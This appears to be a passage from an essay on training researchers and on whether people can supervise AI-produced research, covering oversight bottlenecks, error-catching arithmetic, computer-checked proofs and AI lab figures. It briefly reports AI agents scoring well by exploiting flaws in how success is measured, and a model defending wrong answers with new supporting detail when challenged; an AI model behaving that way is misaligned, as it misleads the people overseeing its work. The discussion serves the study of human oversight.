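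The experiments with school mathematics and the Trio library support this approach, since people who handed over the practice learned less. But the cover-letter experiments show that people can also learn from good AI-made examples, so a complete ban could slow training without improving it. Supervisors would need to work out which tasks teach something. They would also need to protect students who do those tasks themselves, because a student who spends three months on an analysis may lose out to one whose AI did it in a day.

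The geoscientists' letter mentions a study in which American science and engineering graduates whose dissertations contained signs of AI-generated writing were less likely to go into academic research. This does not show that using AI harmed their careers. They may have used it because they had already decided to leave academia.

In *Learning by Collaborating in the Age of AI*, Zheng (2026) instead proposes making training a partnership among people as well as with AI. Students can now get definitions, code and basic technical help without a mentor, so Zheng wants mentors to concentrate on judgement: whether a question is worth asking, how much evidence is enough and when an AI's result is wrong. Students and experts would plan a whole project together, decide where AI could help and mark the points a person must check. Students would take turns at roles such as framing the problem, analysing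 the data and auditing the AI, and would teach their mentors to use the AI tools.

Columbia University tried a version of this in spring 2026 with 20 academics and 15 student interns, who worked on 17 projects. Participants reported more confidence, skill and contact with people in other fields. However, they had chosen to take part, some questions got answers from only about a dozen of the academics, and there was no comparison group. The projects were also mainly about using AI in education. The pilot shows that people liked working this way, but it doesn't establish that students became better researchers.

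The variety of roles may still be valuable, just as graduate students seemed to benefit from the variety of problems that come with teaching. But a student who audits an AI's code for two weeks may not learn enough about programming to spot the less obvious mistakes.

A more radical view is that much traditional training was already wasteful before AI. In *Free the PhD*, pracheeac, a former academic in the life sciences, argues that doctoral students spend about two years reading their way to the edge of a field only because people read slowly. They then get just a few chances to practise choosing an important question, and some never choose one without heavy help from an adviser. With AI to find and explain the literature, they could reach the edge of the field in weeks and spend the rest of the doctorate learning to choose problems.

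This is partly true. About half of the skills measured in the four-year study of biology students did not improve, so time in a laboratory does not guarantee learning. But the essay gives no evidence that students who skip the slow reading would choose better questions. Reading may be how they learn what a good question looks like. A reader of the essay who was new to research pointed out that beginners also have trouble noticing when AI has invented or misreported a paper.

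More practice at choosing research questions would teach students little without feedback, and it can take years to find out whether a question was worth pursuing. Programmes could shorten the wait by using old questions. Students might read ten grant proposals from 2010, rank them by how much they expected each to contribute, and then find out what happened. They could also compare the successful ones to see what they had in common. This would give them far more examples than one doctorate can, but they would be judging other people's questions and would still need practice at coming up with their own.

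All these approaches need somebody to pay for time that produces fewer papers in the short run. Ide suggests subsidies for junior posts that come with good mentors, public support for training like medical residencies, and taxes or limits on some uses of automation. A research funder could similarly set aside money that laboratories can spend on students but not on AI. It would also have to check what the students do, because a laboratory could take the money and leave them watching the AI work, as the trainee surgeons watched the robot.

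## Can people supervise research they could not do themselves?

People can supervise some research they could not do themselves, provided they have a way to check it without doing it. Mathematicians increasingly have such a check, but most laboratory scientists do not.

### What supervisors now do

Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February, according to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The company reported in an October securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September.

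The 26% is an estimate based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and outsiders can check little of the evidence on how AI affects the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an outside study of how much AI speeds up this research, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way.

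Supervising research means choosing the question, checking the work and deciding what follows. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, use the example of finding a solid material to carry lithium ions inside a battery. The supervisor has to choose whether to look for the material that conducts ions best or one that a factory could easily make. If an AI reports a material that conducts extremely well, the supervisor has to check the measurement, because the shape of the sample can distort it, and then decide whether to repeat the measurement, make a larger batch or drop the material.

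People still make most of the decisions at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people set the company's research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what OpenAI's coding agents wrote.

AI is getting better at the smaller choices within a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test that used 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour. Claude was shown only the work up to that point and asked what it would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred the AI's next step to the researcher's 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the AI's step only about 20% of the time.

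A supervisor therefore needs to know when to take the AI's advice. Suppose a researcher chooses badly at three of every ten such moments. Always following the AI would improve about two of those three choices, but it would not improve five or six of the other seven and might make them worse. A researcher who could recognise the three bad choices could follow the AI only on those, without putting the other seven at risk. But bad choices are hard to recognise at the time, and Anthropic identified the detours only afterwards.

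### Evidence that supervisors need the skill

Skilled people often follow an AI when it is wrong. Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work, reports that on tasks within the AI's abilities, it improved the work of below-average consultants by 43% and of the others by 17%. On a management problem beyond its abilities, consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than those without it. The experiment's lead author said that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends".

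In *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021), physicians diagnosed cases with an AI system that gave both correct and incorrect advice. The incorrect advice misled experienced physicians as well as novices.

These two experiments come closest to measuring how well people check AI, because the researchers knew when the AI was wrong and could see whether people went along with it. Both suggest that being able to do a task is not enough to ensure that someone catches the AI's mistakes. Consultants without AI solved the problem more often, so many of those who went wrong with AI could probably have solved it alone, and the experienced physicians could diagnose patients themselves. Neither experiment shows that people need to be able to do a task in order to check it.

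Asking the AI to justify a wrong answer may make a supervisor more convinced of it, if they cannot judge the supporting detail it gives. *Who the Agent Rewards* also describes a study of more than 70 consultants who challenged GPT-4's answers to a business problem. The harder they pressed, the more the AI defended its first answer, often apologising and then restating it with new supporting detail. Newer models may admit mistakes more readily.

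Schwarcz, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Thinking Like a Lawyer in the Age of Generative AI* that lawyers, especially junior ones, often do not understand AI's answers on unfamiliar subjects well enough to evaluate them. They offer this as a reason AI has changed legal practice so little, but slow adoption could have other causes, such as concerns about client confidentiality. In the Minnesota trial, which Schwarcz helped to run, law students who used AI showed no sign of understanding an unfamiliar rule less well than those who did not, but they could check the AI's summary against the original sources.

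Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) compares novices and experts directing Claude Code, the company's coding agent, across about 400,000 sessions. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. An AI model read each session and rated how much the person seemed to know about the task.

| Outcome | Novices | More knowledgeable users |
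|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Gave up without any code after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone except novices) |

A session counted as a verified success if the model judged that the person had achieved their goal and found firm evidence of it, such as passing tests or the person's own confirmation. The comparisons adjust for differences in the type and value of the work.

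Expertise here means knowing the task, not necessarily knowing how to program. An accountant who has never written Python counts as an expert if they can state exactly which rules a bookkeeping program must follow and notice when it breaks one. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they more often say when they are satisfied. These results suggest that people can direct programming they could not do themselves, as long as they understand what the program is for. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching an intermediate level, so a supervisor may need working knowledge of the subject more than mastery.

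But the ratings are partly circular. One sign of expertise was that the person corrected Claude more than Claude corrected them, so people may have looked like experts because their sessions were going well. A person who was satisfied with a faulty analysis could also count as successful. The study is therefore a much better measure of how well people direct an AI than of whether they catch its mistakes.

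The evidence on research leaders is even less direct, because it concerns heads of universities, who do not check individual analyses. Amanda Goodall's *Highly cited leaders and the performance of research universities* (2009) found that universities led by more accomplished scholars tended to do better in research later. Leaders who have done excellent research may be better at choosing people and setting standards, but universities that are already improving may also attract better scholars to lead them.

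### Checking work without being able to do it

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051.

A supervisor can sometimes test an analysis in a similar way. Suppose an AI writes a program to estimate how much a drug lowers blood pressure. A supervisor who could not have written it can make up data in which the drug lowers blood pressure by exactly 5 points, then see whether the program reports about 5. If it reports 12, something is wrong, but a program that reports 5 may still mishandle real data, in which some readings are missing and patients drop out. The supervisor needs some knowledge of how such studies go wrong to decide what else to test.

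Managers also direct specialists whose work they could not do. They rely on specialists' track records, ask for second opinions and hold people accountable for mistakes. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) discusses why delegation can still fail. One reason is the principal–agent problem, which arises when the person doing a task has different goals from the person who assigned it and can withhold information. Most of today's AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but an agent can exploit a flaw in how people measure success and score well without doing what they wanted.

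Junior staff may also hesitate to tell a superior that a request makes no sense. Tomašev and colleagues warn that AI agents may be similarly reluctant, because developers have trained them to follow instructions and they tend to please the user. A surgeon will probably object if a hospital manager asks for something absurd, but an AI may carry out a badly framed analysis without objecting. A supervisor who does not know the field well enough to frame the analysis properly may therefore get less protection from an AI than from a human specialist.

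The amount of AI work also makes supervision difficult. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was getting 3.1 workdays of effort from AI agents for every workday of human labour. If checking a day of an agent's work takes two hours, checking all of it would take each person more than six hours of an eight-hour day. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck.

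AI can do some of the reviewing. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past changes to its code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of claude.ai. This is valuable because the company's engineers had let all of those bugs through, but the reviewer would have missed the other two-thirds too.

### Proofs that a computer can check

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in Lean, a programming language for stating proofs precisely. The computer confirms that every step follows from the ones before it, so a person can rely on the result without being able to find the proof, or even follow it.

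Fermat's Last Theorem is an example of what this makes possible. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, but few people can follow his proof. Anthropic reports that Claude, working largely on its own, wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days.

Lean can confirm that the proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to judge whether the statement is the intended one. If the statement accidentally covered only n = 4, instead of every whole number above 2, Lean would still accept a correct proof, but Fermat had already proved that case in the seventeenth century. A statement could also include assumptions that contradict each other, which would make the proof worthless because anything follows from a contradiction.

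Reading a theorem's statement is far less work than finding its proof, but how much the reader needs to know depends on the theorem. Many people who remember school algebra could learn to check that Fermat's Last Theorem is stated correctly in Lean. Checking the statement of a theorem in topology, the mathematics of shapes and spaces, may require knowing exactly how mathematicians define each kind of space.

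People may also be able to trust a proof without learning much from it. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Thang Luong, who works on AI for mathematics, predicts "proof indigestion", in which AI produces breakthroughs faster than people can review them. This matters less if people only need to know whether a theorem is true. But to decide which theorem to tackle next, they often need to understand why the last proof worked, and a successful check in Lean does not explain that by itself.

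### How many errors get through?

Outside mathematics, supervisors usually miss some errors. The share of results with an undetected error depends on how often the AI makes errors and how many of them the supervisor catches:

undetected errors = error rate × (1 − share caught).

The figures below are invented, and for simplicity each faulty result has one error.

| Supervisor and AI | Results with an error | Errors caught | Results with an undetected error |
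|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled supervisor, weaker AI | 10% | 80% | 2% |
| Less skilled supervisor, better AI | 4% | 50% | 2% |

In this example, the AI's improvement exactly offsets the supervisor's lower skill. If the AI's error rate fell further, to 2%, the error rate after the less skilled supervisor's check would be only 1%. Research can therefore become more reliable even as people get worse at checking it.

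The share of errors a supervisor catches can also fall without any loss of skill. Suppose an AI produces 100 analyses, of which six contain obvious errors and four contain subtle ones. The supervisor catches all six obvious errors and two of the subtle ones, which is 80% of the total. A better AI then stops making the obvious errors. The supervisor still catches two of the four subtle ones, which is now 50% of the total. Two errors get through in both cases, so the finished research is no more reliable even though the AI has improved. As Bainbridge argued about industrial plants, automation can leave people with the cases that need the most skill.

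The calculation treats all errors as equally serious. In 100 analyses, two mislabelled graphs and two false claims that a drug is safe would both count as 2%. The calculation also gives only a rate, and AI can raise the number of undetected errors by increasing the amount of research. If a laboratory goes from 100 analyses a year to 300, the same 2% means six undetected errors instead of two.

A second reviewer helps only if they catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose an AI makes errors in 4% of its analyses, and a person and another AI each catch half of them. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, only 1% of the analyses contain an uncaught error. If they miss the same errors, 2% do, the same as with one reviewer.

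AI reviewers may well share blind spots with the AI whose work they check. Bisht and colleagues asked 12 leading models from four providers for scientific hypotheses and found that their answers tended to converge. They compared ideas rather than mistakes, but the result is a reason to doubt that a second model's opinion is fully independent. A person who learned the subject from the same AI might also share some of its blind spots.

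### Why experiments and long projects are harder to check

Most experimental claims have nothing like Lean to check them. Bisht and colleagues point out that a computer can check a proof within seconds, while calculating whether a new material is likely to be stable takes hours and gives only an indirect answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and somebody then has to interpret the result.

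*Conjecture Machines* describes a case involving Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's AI agent for proposing hypotheses. The microbiologist José Penadés and colleagues had spent most of a decade working out how a family of drug-resistant bacteria spreads its resistance. Before they published the answer, Co-Scientist took two days to produce five possible explanations and ranked the correct one first. Penadés could see immediately that it was right, but only because his team had already done the experiments. A supervisor without those results would have had five plausible explanations and no quick way to choose between them.

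In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University picked two existing drugs that might treat scarring of the liver, and Co-Scientist picked three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, but two of the AI's drugs blocked the scarring. Peltz had decades of expertise, and it still took an experiment to find out which suggestions were good. These examples show that expert judgement can be a poor substitute for a test, but the AI's developer chose which successes to publish, so they do not show how often its suggestions work.

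Expertise may matter more for deciding which results to doubt. Bisht and colleagues note that experienced researchers can tell when a curve has the wrong shape or a result looks too clean, without being able to explain exactly how. Students learn much of this tacit judgement by working alongside other scientists.

Experts can also be wrong about what to doubt. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern in a crystal that was impossible under the accepted theory. Other scientists were hostile to the finding for years, but it was correct, and Shechtman won a Nobel prize for it in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think an AI trained on the published literature would probably have discarded the result. They also cite an experiment in which language models could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. A supervisor who relied on AI to decide when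 to change direction might therefore pursue a wrong hypothesis for too long.

Long projects are hard to check because one unnoticed mistake can undermine everything that follows. If a project has 100 steps, and each has a 1% chance of an error that nobody catches, the chance that at least one error gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Checking only the final report may not reveal such an error, so somebody has to follow the work as it develops. At OpenAI, more than half of the successful agent tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

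Giving a long project a simple score makes it easier to check, but the score may not measure what people care about. In one project, Anthropic had AI agents investigate whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the performance lost under weak supervision they could recover. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, and the agents recovered 97% over 800 hours of combined work. But people had chosen the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, neither of which is apparent from the 97% alone.

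The people who now supervise such projects mostly learned to do research before AI could do much of it. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, considers people still better than AI at recognising which questions are important and at understanding experiments in ways they cannot fully put into words. If today's supervisors owe those abilities to years of doing research, their success is weak evidence that people without that experience could do the same job.
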